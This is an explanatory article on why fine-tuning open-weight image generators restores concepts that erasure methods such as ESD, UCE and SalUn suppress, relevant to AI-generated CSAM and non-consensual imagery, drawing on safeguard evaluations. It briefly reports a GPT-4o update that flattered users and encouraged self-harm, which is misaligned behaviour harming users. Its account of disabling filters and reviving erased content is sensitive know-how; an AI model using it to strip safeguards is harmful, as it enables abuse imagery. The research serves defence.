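# Open-weight image models: why fine-tuning removes their safeguards, and what filtering training data can and cannot prevent

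## What is an open-weight image model, and which safeguards come with it?

An open-weight image model is a picture generator that anyone can download, run and change, because the company or group that trained it has published its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image are examples. Users can reach a hosted model, such as GPT Image 2 or Nano Banana Pro, only through a company's service. They send a description of the picture they want, called a prompt, and the service returns the picture.

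People use both kinds for illustrations, advertisements and product photographs. Some people also use them to make sexual images of children, or of real adults without their consent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. Developers know about these uses and add safeguards. How effective a safeguard is depends a good deal on where it is located, because anyone who downloads a model gains control over some safeguards and leaves others on the developer's servers.

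### What the safeguards should prevent

United States law defines child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct that involves anyone under 18. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) applies that definition to images produced by a model, called AI-generated CSAM. These images cause harm even though they are not photographs. Creţu and colleagues list damage to the reputation and mental health of children whose likeness appears, renewed victimisation of abuse survivors, and extra work for investigators trying to find real cases.

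Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that possessing CSAM is a crime in most countries. Laws around the world also cover photographic AI-generated CSAM that reproduces a real child's likeness. The legal status, terminology and penalties for drawings, cartoons and other fictional depictions vary by country, so lawyers still dispute how the law treats some AI-generated material.

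Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual pictures of real people, made or shared without their consent. It poses a different problem for safeguards because consent is not visible in a picture. Software can try to estimate whether a person looks under 18, but it cannot determine from a nude picture of an adult whether that adult agreed.

### How a diffusion model learns to make pictures

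The open-weight models named above are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce a picture. The network that removes the noise is called the denoiser. Developers train it by giving it noisy pictures and correcting its estimates of the noise.

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version that later work builds on. The training program takes a picture from the dataset, picks a noise level at random and mixes the two:

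$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is a grid of random numbers of the same size, and $t$ is the step, from 1 (almost clean) to 1,000 (almost pure noise). As $t$ increases, $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly one to nearly zero. Halfway through the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, the picture has a weight of about 0.28 and the noise a weight of about 0.96, so little of the picture is still visible.

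The denoiser then receives the noisy picture, the step number and, in a text-to-image model, the caption $c$. It returns an estimate of the noise, $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all its parameters. Training adjusts those parameters to make this quantity small:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences between the true and estimated noise at every position. The $\mathbb{E}$ means the average of that sum over all the captioned pictures in the dataset, all noise levels and all random draws of noise.

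A network can learn to draw by guessing noise, because subtracting the noise from a noisy picture recovers the clean one. *A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows this by rewriting the true and predicted noise in terms of the true and predicted clean picture. When a picture of a bicycle is nearly all noise, the denoiser can do well only if its parameters encode what bicycles tend to look like and what the word "bicycle" in a caption implies. The dataset shapes the finished model only through the average error in these noise predictions. Nothing in the procedure gives bicycles, or any other subject, a separate set of parameters that a developer could later delete.

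To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the denoiser estimate the noise, removes some of it and repeats. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, but current models need far fewer.

Two variations are common. In the first, the program sometimes blanks out the caption during training, as *Reason out Your Layout* (2023) describes, so that the denoiser can also estimate noise without a prompt. At generation time, the program compares the estimates with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference, which makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. In the second, used by many newer models, the denoiser predicts a related quantity instead of the noise itself; *DiT-Air* (2025) lists a "velocity" and a "vector field" among the options. The training loop still consists of corrupting a picture, making a prediction, measuring the error and adjusting the model.

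### The three parts

Running a denoiser on millions of pixel values takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reduced this by running the denoiser on a compressed version of the picture. Their design is why people usually describe an image model as having three parts.

One half of the image autoencoder compresses a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, and the other half expands such a grid back into a picture that looks almost the same. In Stable Diffusion, according to *LGTM* (2026), the smaller grid has an eighth of the height, an eighth of the width and four numbers at each position. A colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels therefore shrinks from 3,145,728 numbers to 65,536. The noise goes onto this smaller grid.

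The text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The denoiser uses those lists at every step, through layers that connect regions of the picture to words in the prompt. The denoiser determines everything else, including what goes where and what a face or a shadow looks like.

Developers often train only the denoiser. *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model that combines the text encoder from an existing language model and the autoencoder from FLUX.2, both unchanged, with a denoiser of 5 billion parameters trained from scratch. Creţu and colleagues call this the standard approach, since training all three parts costs more and the denoiser is the one that learns to map text to pictures. A developer who carefully filters the denoiser's training pictures therefore still inherits two parts that somebody else trained on other data.

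*Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) covers some newer designs that do not fit the three-part description because they drop the compression and work on pixels again.

### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning runs the same training loop again, starting from the finished parameters and using a new, usually small, set of pictures. The parameters shift to lower the average error on the new pictures only. The error calculation no longer includes the original dataset or reflects the developer's choices about what to leave out of it.

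Most reasons for fine-tuning an image model are ordinary. A retailer may want its products rendered correctly, and a studio may want a consistent style. A variant that researchers call personalisation fits the model to one subject so that it can place that subject in new scenes. The subject can be a pet, a handbag or a real person, so personalisation can be used to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

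Changing all of a model's parameters takes a lot of memory, and the result is as large as the original. Low-rank adapters avoid both costs. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced them for language models, but the method applies to any network built from large matrices, and image models are built that way too. A matrix here is a rectangular table of parameters. The original matrix $W_0$ stays fixed, and training produces only a correction to it:

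$$W = W_0 + BA$$

$B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, and their product has the same shape as $W_0$. A matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns has 1,048,576 entries, and ordinary fine-tuning may change every one. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 1,024 × 8 entries and $A$ has 8 × 1,024, which makes 16,384 together, or one sixty-fourth of the original count. The correction can then only be a sum of eight matrices, each a single column multiplied by a single row. Hu and colleagues found that adapters restricted in this way usually matched or beat full fine-tuning on the language tasks they tried.

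The savings grow with the size of the model. For the language model GPT-3, Hu and colleagues shrank the file for a fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. So people can swap adapters in and out of one base model and share them without it. Users can also make the change permanent by adding $BA$ to $W_0$, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

### Who holds the parameters

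A model can be both open-weight and hosted. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announced a model of 5.6 billion parameters that people can download or use through the company's own service. The smallest build runs on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. The pictures are much the same either way, but the company's position afterwards is different.

A company that hosts a model keeps its parameters, so users cannot alter them unless the host sells fine-tuning as a service, and then only by the methods it offers. The host also sees users' requests. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced a new tool for detecting CSAM and warnings that interrupt attempts to find it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the company will remove the flagged conversation,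 suspend the user's access for 24 hours and, after repeated violations, may close the account or report the person to the authorities. These steps all require the request to pass through OpenAI's computers, whereas a developer receives no requests from someone running a downloaded model at home.

Developers also lose the ability to reliably withdraw a model once they release its weights. Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted language model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could stop distributing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but no reliable method exists for preventing people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

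Some releases are only partly open. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) describes a model that the public uses through a service, while companies can license the parameters and fine-tune them on their own machines. The developer gives up control over those copies but presumably knows who has them.

"Open-weight" also means less than "open source". According to the European Open Source AI Index, which catalogues what developers disclose, FLUX.2 [dev] has downloadable parameters but no published training code or list of data sources. Outsiders can change such a model freely but cannot check what its developer filtered out of the training images.

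### Where a safeguard can sit

Safeguards for an open-weight image model can be put in four places: the training data, the parameters, filters attached to the model, and the rules in licences and hosting terms. Black Forest Labs uses all four. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes its practice in unusual detail, though it is a developer's account of its own products.

Developers can filter harmful pictures out of the training data before they train a model. Black Forest Labs removes several categories of nude and pornographic pictures, and works with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that combats child abuse imagery online, to remove known CSAM. Developers can find known CSAM by hash matching, which compares a numerical fingerprint of each picture with a list of fingerprints of illegal ones.

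After the main training, the company changes the model's parameters through further rounds of fine-tuning to suppress certain concepts, a form of what researchers call concept erasure. It hired the testing firm Cinder to try to get abusive output from its FLUX.2 models with nearly 4,000 prompts, and reports that suppression cut successful attempts by 77 to 98 percent compared with earlier versions of the same models. That is a large reduction for people who only type prompts or upload pictures, but the company says the tests could not directly measure what happens when someone fine-tunes the model or applies an adapter.

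Both of these measures are built into the parameters, so every copy of the model includes them. An attached filter is separate software that checks the prompt before the model runs, or the picture afterwards, and blocks what it recognises as forbidden. It doesn't change what the model itself would produce from a given prompt and starting noise. Users can't bypass a filter on a host's server, because everything they receive passes through it. The owner of a private computer, however, chooses which programs run, and Casper and colleagues describe filters there as trivial to disable. They still think filters are worth releasing alongside open models, and that seems right. A business that puts an image generator on its website has strong reasons to run them, and they then restrict its customers just as a host's filters would. Black Forest Labs reports that in follow-up tests with Cinder, standard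 moderation of this kind nearly eliminated the abusive output that suppression had missed, though this result applies only where the operator uses such moderation.

Developers can try to make that choice a duty through the licence. Under the terms in Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev* model card (the page that documents a released model), anyone who uses the model must run filters or review output by hand. The company may check known deployers at random, but that excludes a person who works alone and publishes nothing. The smaller FLUX.2 klein base 4B comes with no such contractual duty. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* card lists non-consensual intimate imagery among the uses to avoid, then states that nothing in the card restricts or modifies the licence, which is the permissive Apache 2.0. NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b* page, for a closely related version, advises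 users to add their own content filters, abuse monitoring and access controls, and makes them responsible for staying within the law.

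## What does post-training suppression change in the model?

Black Forest Labs suppresses unwanted concepts through a form of concept erasure, which changes a trained model's parameters so that it stops producing a chosen concept. In this research, a concept is any property that a picture either shows or does not show, such as a person wearing glasses. Training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered pictures took 150,000 hours of processor time, while some erasure methods finish in under a minute, which is too quick to redo the model's learning.

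### Training the denoiser to steer away

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) introduced Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, which many later methods build on. The program normally exaggerates the difference a prompt makes to the noise estimate. ESD trains the model's parameters to reverse that difference for one concept.

The training program keeps two copies of the denoiser, one frozen and one adjustable. The adjustable copy takes the concept's name as its prompt and produces a half-finished, still noisy picture. The frozen copy then estimates the noise in that picture twice, once with the concept's name and once with no prompt. The program combines the two estimates into a target:

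$$e_{\text{target}} = e(\text{no prompt}) - \lambda\,[\,e(\text{concept}) - e(\text{no prompt})\,]$$

It then adjusts the second copy so that its estimate, given the concept's name, moves closer to the target. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push and is usually 1.

An estimate has a number for every position in the grid, but this example uses just one. Suppose the frozen copy estimates 0.2 with no prompt and 0.5 with the concept's name, so the name raises the estimate by 0.3. With $\lambda = 1$, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, which is as far below the no-prompt estimate as 0.5 is above it. With $\lambda = 0$, the target would be 0.2, and the model would learn to make the same estimate for the concept's name as for no prompt.

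The reversal grows at generation time, when the program multiplies the difference that a prompt makes so that the picture follows the prompt. If the program triples that difference, the original model produces 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. The edited model produces 0.2 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.7, provided its no-prompt estimate has stayed at 0.2, so the same step pushes the picture away from its prompt.

Gandikota and colleagues derive the target from a statement about probabilities:

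$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{P_{\text{old}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(c \mid x)^{\lambda}}$$

Here $P_{\text{old}}(c \mid x)$ is the original model's probability that picture $x$ shows concept $c$. If two pictures were equally likely before, and one has a 0.9 probability of showing the concept and the other 0.1, then with $\lambda = 1$ the first should become nine times less likely than the second. The developer does not have to collect example pictures, because everything on the right-hand side comes from the original model. The method therefore depends on that model having learned the concept. A denoiser that had never learned it would give much the same estimate with and without the concept's name, so there would be no difference to reverse.

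The effect of erasing a concept depends on which layers training changes. Cross-attention layers link the picture to the prompt. The other layers process the picture itself, and they help draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". When Gandikota and colleagues changed only the cross-attention layers to erase Van Gogh's style, the style disappeared from pictures whose prompt named him, and other artists' styles hardly changed. Changing the other layers removed aspects of his style from pictures in many artists' styles. The researchers recommend changing these other layers to erase nudity, because models often produce it from prompts that never mention it.

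### Rewriting what a word does

Closed-form methods calculate new parameters directly, without a training loop. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best known of these, UCE, which edits only the cross-attention layers. Each of these layers multiplies $c$, the list of numbers that represents a word, by two matrices. One product, the key, determines which regions of the picture respond to the word, and the other, the value, determines what the word contributes there.

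For each matrix, UCE looks for the new version $W$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W c_i - W_{\text{old}}\, c_i^{*} \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W c_j - W_{\text{old}}\, c_j \rVert^2$$

$E$ is the list of concepts to erase, $P$ is the list to preserve, and $c_i^{*}$ is the replacement for each erased concept. The replacement for an artist's name might be "art", and the replacement for "nudity" is the empty prompt. The first part pushes the new matrix to treat an erased word as the old matrix treated its replacement. The second part pushes it to treat the preserved words as the old matrix did. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the first part as the general form of closed-form editing.

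The two parts can conflict. In an example with single numbers, the old $W$ is 2, and an erased word and a preserved word both have the value 1 because the text encoder represents them almost identically. The erased word should now produce 1, and the preserved word should still produce 2. The best compromise is $W = 1.5$, which meets neither target. Real words have long lists of numbers, which leaves much more room to keep them apart, but that room is limited. UCE could erase 100 artists from Stable Diffusion with little loss of general quality, but erasing 500 raised the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 14.5 to 72.4. FID compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and a lower score is better.

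UCE leaves the layers that process the picture itself exactly as they were. The erased word simply no longer leads to the same place.

### Choosing the parameters first

ESD and UCE fix in advance which layers to edit. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead chooses individual parameters by measuring how strongly the ordinary denoising error on pictures of the concept responds to a small change in each one. It leaves the most responsive half adjustable and freezes the rest.

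The program then trains the adjustable half to respond to the concept's prompt as it would to a different one, so that "airplane" produces something other than an airplane. At the same time, it repeats ordinary training on other pictures to limit the damage. When Fan and colleagues picked the parameters at random instead, the model could produce noise for the erased class and worse pictures of other things. With the proper selection, Stable Diffusion avoided the erased class in 99.8 percent of pictures on average across ten classes, such as churches and parachutes, compared with 99.4 percent for ESD.

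Later methods modify parts of the model that vary widely in size. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) lists some that delete single weights, one that switches off neurons during the early denoising steps, and one that retrains whole blocks of the network. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) replaces the layer through which the text encoder's output enters the rest of the model. The new layer splits the prompt's content into separate features, so that those belonging to a concept can be found and redirected. Users cannot detach this layer the way they could detach a filter, but anyone who has the parameters can still train them further.

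### Suppression and removal

All these methods start with a model that has learned the concept and change how it responds to that concept, rather than rebuilding the model without it. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods by how they change the response. Some redirect the concept's prompt to something else, as UCE and SalUn do. Others steer the image away from the concept, as ESD does, and others weaken the internal signals the concept triggers.

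Retraining a model from scratch on everything except the unwanted data is nevertheless the usual standard for removal. Fan and colleagues call it the gold standard and judge an edited model by how closely it matches the retrained one. They made that comparison on small models but not on Stable Diffusion, because retraining it would have taken too much computation. Their 99.8 percent figure therefore measures how often the named class was absent from the generated images, which a model could achieve without having forgotten anything.

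The standard is also harder to apply to a concept than to a list of files, because nobody has a definite set of images to leave out. Gandikota and colleagues point out in their ESD paper that a model may learn what nudity looks like from a large and unknown part of its training data.

An edited model's output does not show whether a concept is gone either. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) observe in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a diffusion model produces a coherent picture even from a prompt of random letters. If an edited model responds to "a picture of a dog" with a landscape, it may have lost the ability to draw dogs, or it may only have stopped connecting the word to them. They call the first case destruction-based removal. The prompt still steers towards dogs, but the model can no longer draw one, so it produces something nearby instead. They call the second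 case guidance-based avoidance.

To tell these apart, Lu and colleagues tracked what the model drew in place of the concept as erasure progressed. ESD's substitutes varied widely, which fits avoidance. Methods that directly lower the concept's likelihood, such as by running training in reverse on pictures of it, tended to settle on one consistent substitute. This evidence is suggestive at best, and they accept that an avoiding model can also produce consistent substitutes. The methods that erased more thoroughly did more harm to unrelated concepts, which the edited models drew recognisably in 52 to 60 percent of pictures, compared with 70 to 75 percent for ESD, UCE and a related closed-form method.

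Researchers have found erased concepts still present in models' parameters. One such study, *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024), covers nine erasure methods. These findings undercut an early hope for concept erasure, expressed in 2023 when Gandikota and colleagues wrote that ESD removed a concept from the parameters and so made them safe to distribute.

Routine edits to a model can also bring back suppressed content, even when nobody is trying to. Cheng and colleagues used SalUn to erase six artistic styles one after another. Right after the first style was erased, it was absent from 84 percent of the pictures generated from prompts for it. After the sixth erasure, it was absent from only 64 percent. They conclude that SalUn had hidden the style temporarily. Their own method kept the style out of at least 98 percent of such pictures, but its accuracy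 on everything else fell from 91 to 67 percent over the six rounds.

### The FLUX.2 evaluation

These studies mostly test the erasure of painting styles, household objects or adult nudity. Black Forest Labs' February 2026 account of FLUX.2 is one of the few that address AI-generated CSAM and NCII directly, and it covers models in current use. The company's rounds of fine-tuning targeted both images generated from text prompts and edits of uploaded images. It does not say which erasure objective it used.

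Cinder, the firm Black Forest Labs hired for the tests, examined early, intermediate and final versions of five models. Some of its roughly 3,800 prompts stated the abusive request openly, while others disguised it. People labelled the resulting images, counting them as potential CSAM based on apparent age together with nudity or other sexual or abusive features. For potential NCII, they considered undress and whether the person was still identifiable.

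With the reported reduction of 77 to 98 percent, between 2 and 23 of every 100 attempts that succeeded on an earlier version would still succeed on the final one. The small klein models, which the company expects people to run on their own machines most often, had the fewest vulnerabilities. That is encouraging because copies run this way are the least likely to have a working filter.

Cinder ran the same evaluation on other popular open-weight models, including ones from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the FLUX.2 models showed over ten times fewer vulnerabilities. The difference is probably real, because a gap that wide is hard to produce by choosing prompts favourably. Its exact size is less certain, because the published chart shows each model's result relative to the worst performer, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, instead of the share of prompts that succeeded, and models that could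 not edit uploaded pictures received only the text prompts. The filtering of FLUX.2's training data may also explain part of the gap.

The labellers also recorded how a model avoided producing abusive content, for example by ignoring the prompt, cropping the picture or obscuring part of it. These are changes in how the model responds, and they don't show whether it has lost the ability to produce such content. Black Forest Labs also expects its suppression to make the model harder to modify for abuse later, requiring more expertise, data and computing power, but the evaluation did not measure that.

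### What erasure costs in ordinary pictures

The company's account compares the general quality of finished models but does not show how suppression changed ordinary pictures. Academic tests show this, though mostly on old versions of Stable Diffusion.

*Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent study. It tests 16 methods of removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one of them in two versions. It also tests the edited models on harmless prompts that combine objects, colours, positions or numbers, such as "a green banana and a brown dog". The table shows some of the results. ACE, SPM and EraseDiff are further erasure methods. The second column gives the success rate on 200 prompts that drew nudity from the original model, and the last two columns are scores between 0 and 1.

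| Model | Nudity avoided | Average composition score | Two objects in one picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.321 | 0.351 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.321 | 0.343 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.324 | 0.268 |
| ESD | 93.0% | 0.287 | 0.240 |
| SPM | 59.0% | 0.322 | 0.323 |
| SalUn | 100% | 0.166 | 0.035 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.052 | 0.003 |

SalUn and EraseDiff removed all the nudity but also most of the model's ability to draw two objects in the same picture. SPM kept that ability but left nudity in 41 percent of the pictures. Averaged over all the methods, scores fell by 41 percent for positioning objects correctly, 29 percent for colour and 23 percent for counting.

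After ESD, the model's two-object score fell by almost a third, but its single-object score fell only from 0.925 to 0.903 and its FID rose only from 17.87 to 17.96. A developer who checked only the last two measures could easily miss the damage.

Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that strong erasure usually harms composition. ACE is an important exception, so the trade-off seems to be a tendency of current methods rather than a law. But when the researchers made the nudity prompts harmless, changing "a naked man" to "a man", ACE's score fell by 15 percent, compared with only 2 percent for UCE. The original model was also poor at composition, with a two-object score of only 0.351. Current models are much better at this, and it is not known whether they would lose a similar share. Kumar and colleagues note that most evaluations of training-based erasure have used the older network design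 that Stable Diffusion 1.4 shares.

Composition probably suffers because the matrices that connect an unwanted word to the picture also connect "green" to "banana". *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports that after "couch" was erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant. This kind of leakage, where an adjective meant for the erased object is applied to another one, rose by 17 to 26 percent across six erasure methods.

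Dai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery*, found the same fault in a method that subtracts the concept from the encoded prompt at generation time, without changing the model's parameters. When "car" was erased, the yellow of a yellow car appeared on a tree that should have been green. They roughly halved this leakage by tracking which adjective belongs to which noun. Their method also doesn't change the parameters, so the owner of a downloaded copy could leave it out, as with an attached filter.

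Erasure also spreads to related concepts. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tests this with 5,056 prompts about everyday objects in various sizes, colours and materials. Objects that erasure should have preserved appeared in about 92 percent of the original model's pictures, but in only 53 to 67 percent of the edited models' pictures. Losses were greatest for the concepts closest to the erased one. Yet erasing a broad category such as "vehicle" often failed to remove its members, such as cars.

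*Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) reports that a method called Receler reduced recognisable cats from 100 percent of pictures to 5 percent. It also reduced tigers from 100 to 27 percent and lynxes from 94 to 12, while houses and hot-air balloons stayed at 100. Another method, ESD, preserved most of the tigers but still produced a cat 14 percent of the time.

Erasing nudity can damage a model's ability to draw people, because the two concepts are closely related. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (Kim, Cha and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to steering the erased concept towards the empty prompt. The empty prompt describes no scene, so the edit discards the person and the layout along with the nudity. Their method instead trains the model on pairs of pictures that differ only in nudity, so that it learns to draw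 the same person clothed.

Repair training is another common remedy, but it mainly helps the concepts that a developer thinks to include. Cheng and colleagues applied SalUn, with its repair step, to a version of Stable Diffusion and tested it on everyday scenes outside the repaired set. FID worsened from 37.3 to 49.7. Their own method omits the repair and trains the model to respond to the concept's name as it would to a blank prompt, which is the $\lambda = 0$ case of ESD's formula. That method's FID was 34.4, slightly better than the original model's.

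That result is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' objection to the empty prompt. The difference may come from what each group erased. Cheng and colleagues tested mainly painting styles and common objects. A model can remove Van Gogh's brushwork from a picture of a dog and still show the dog, but nudity is harder to separate from the person.

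## Why does fine-tuning bring suppressed content back?

Someone may fine-tune a model on harmless pictures and bring back a suppressed concept by accident, or train it on pictures of that concept to restore it deliberately. Papers call these results concept recovery, concept resurgence or revival, and they don't always distinguish between the two situations. Accidental recovery is harder to explain because the new pictures don't show the suppressed concept.

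### Recovery as a side effect

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested accidental recovery across seven erasure methods. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each method, measured how often the model still drew those concepts, then fine-tuned it on other pictures and measured again. Four of the methods were ESD, UCE, SalUn and EraseDiff. Two more, SDD and SHS, also work by further training, and the seventh, MACE, combines a closed-form edit with low-rank adapters.

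The researchers erased 100 celebrities, the film character Iron Man, three kinds of object (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe content (self-harm, hate, violence and harassment). In each case, they then fine-tuned the model on pictures of the same general kind that left out whatever they had erased. After erasing the 100 celebrities, for instance, they used pictures of ten others. After erasing cars, ships and birds, they used pictures of subjects such as trout, roses and oak trees.

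The table gives the scores before and after fine-tuning. Each score is roughly the share of pictures in which an automatic checker found the erased concept, so a low score means suppression is working.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.000 → 0.355 | no score |
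| SHS | 0.075 → 0.893 | 0.000 → 0.133 | 0.399 → 0.999 | 0.403 → 0.848 |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.000 → 0.100 | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.840 → 0.872 |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.000 → 0.367 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.100 → 0.267 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 |

After ESD, the model drew a recognisable erased celebrity for about one prompt in seven, but fine-tuning on other celebrities raised that to nineteen in twenty. EraseDiff had removed the objects almost completely, but fine-tuning restored nearly all of that content. MACE lost part of its effect on celebrities, and UCE lost almost none. Iron Man returned less often than the celebrities did, but that test used only five different prompts, so its figures are rough.

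A steady score after fine-tuning doesn't always mean that the erasure worked. UCE's score for unsafe content rose only from 0.649 to 0.670, but Suriyakumar and colleagues chose prompts whose pictures a classifier had flagged at least 70 percent of the time. UCE had therefore suppressed very little, so there was little to recover. The same applies to SalUn's score of 0.840. UCE redirects particular words, so it suits a celebrity's name much better than violence, which many different prompts can produce. SDD has no score for unsafe content because its erasure had already left the model unable to draw anything.

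Results for three of the methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1 look similar. With ESD, the score for celebrities rose from 0.291 to 0.929, and the score for unsafe content rose from 0.155 to 0.780. Recovery is common but not universal, since the celebrity score stayed below 0.01 with UCE and Iron Man did not return after ESD.

Some fine-tuned models also drew an erased object, such as a car, when the prompt asked for something else, such as an airplane. This happened in fewer than 1 percent of 2,000 prompts, but it is still a concern for developers because the user never asked for the erased content.

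The new pictures in these experiments came from an image generator, which may be a weakness. If the generator was the original model or a close relative, training on its output could by itself pull the edited model back towards the original. George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, reduced that risk by using a newer generator, and the erased content still came back. They erased golf balls from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned it on one subject after another, from golf clubs and tennis balls to yoga mats and piano keyboards. They used a classifier to remove any training picture that contained a golf ball.

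According to the supplement to *The Illusion of Unlearning*, the ESD model drew no recognisable golf balls before fine-tuning. It drew them in 34 percent of pictures after fine-tuning on four subjects and in 54 percent after all ten. The original model drew them in 98 percent, so the concept came back only partly. With three other methods, UCE, MACE and Receler, the final figure was 15 percent or less.

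George and colleagues' labels can make a method look safer than it is. The researchers count a concept as revived only if a classifier recognises it in at least 30 percent of pictures and the pictures match their prompts almost as well as the original model's did. For adult nudity, they label MACE and Receler resistant because the pictures didn't match their prompts well enough. Yet the share of pictures in which the classifier detected nudity rose from 16 to 70 percent with MACE and from 0 to 61 percent with Receler. For preventing abusive pictures, those detections matter more than how closely a picture follows its prompt.

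Results for the same method also differ between teams. George and colleagues found that UCE erased golf balls well but left Van Gogh's style recognisable in 31 percent of pictures before any fine-tuning. In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) found golf balls in 80 percent of pictures straight after UCE, but Van Gogh's style in only 11 percent. They suspect that UCE is sensitive to how the developer configures it. Good scores in one study are therefore weak evidence that UCE will work as well elsewhere.

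Erased concepts seem to return more strongly when the new pictures resemble them. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then taught the model to draw one particular dog. When guns had been erased with ESD, this fine-tuning raised the share of gun prompts that produced a gun from 2 percent to between 6 and 24 percent, depending on the type of fine-tuning. Erased celebrities returned far more, almost completely, after training on other celebrities, though the two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

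*Safety Alignment Backfires* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) also reports stronger recovery from more similar pictures. When prompts asked for an artist's signature, 3 percent of pictures from FLUX.1, a newer model, contained one. After fine-tuning on cartoons without signatures, 25 percent did. The researchers interpret this increase as the return of something the developer had suppressed, but the developer had not disclosed what it suppressed. The cartoon style could also explain the increase, since drawings carry signatures more often than photographs do.

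### Features that concepts share

The most natural explanation is that a denoiser uses many of the same parameters to draw different subjects. The parameters that make a golf ball round, white and shaded on one side also help to draw eggs and pearls. Training the model on one subject therefore changes how it draws others.

A little calculus makes this more precise. The gradient of an error is a list with one number per parameter, showing how quickly the error grows as that parameter increases. Training takes a small step in the opposite direction. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the error on the new pictures, and $g_c$ the gradient of the error on pictures of the erased concept. A step of size $\eta$ then changes the error on the erased concept by approximately

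$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\, (g_{\text{new}} \cdot g_c)$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For a model with only two parameters, suppose $g_{\text{new}}$ is (3, 1) and $g_c$ is (1, −1). The product is 3 − 1 = 2, so a step that improves the model on the new pictures also improves its noise estimates for pictures of the erased concept. If $g_c$ were (−1, 3), the product would be zero and the step would have no immediate effect on the concept.

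Aladawi and colleagues give a similar condition for revival, but they use the gradient of the erasure loss and state that the product must be positive. With that loss, the product would have to be negative, because a step that undoes the erasure must increase the erasure loss.

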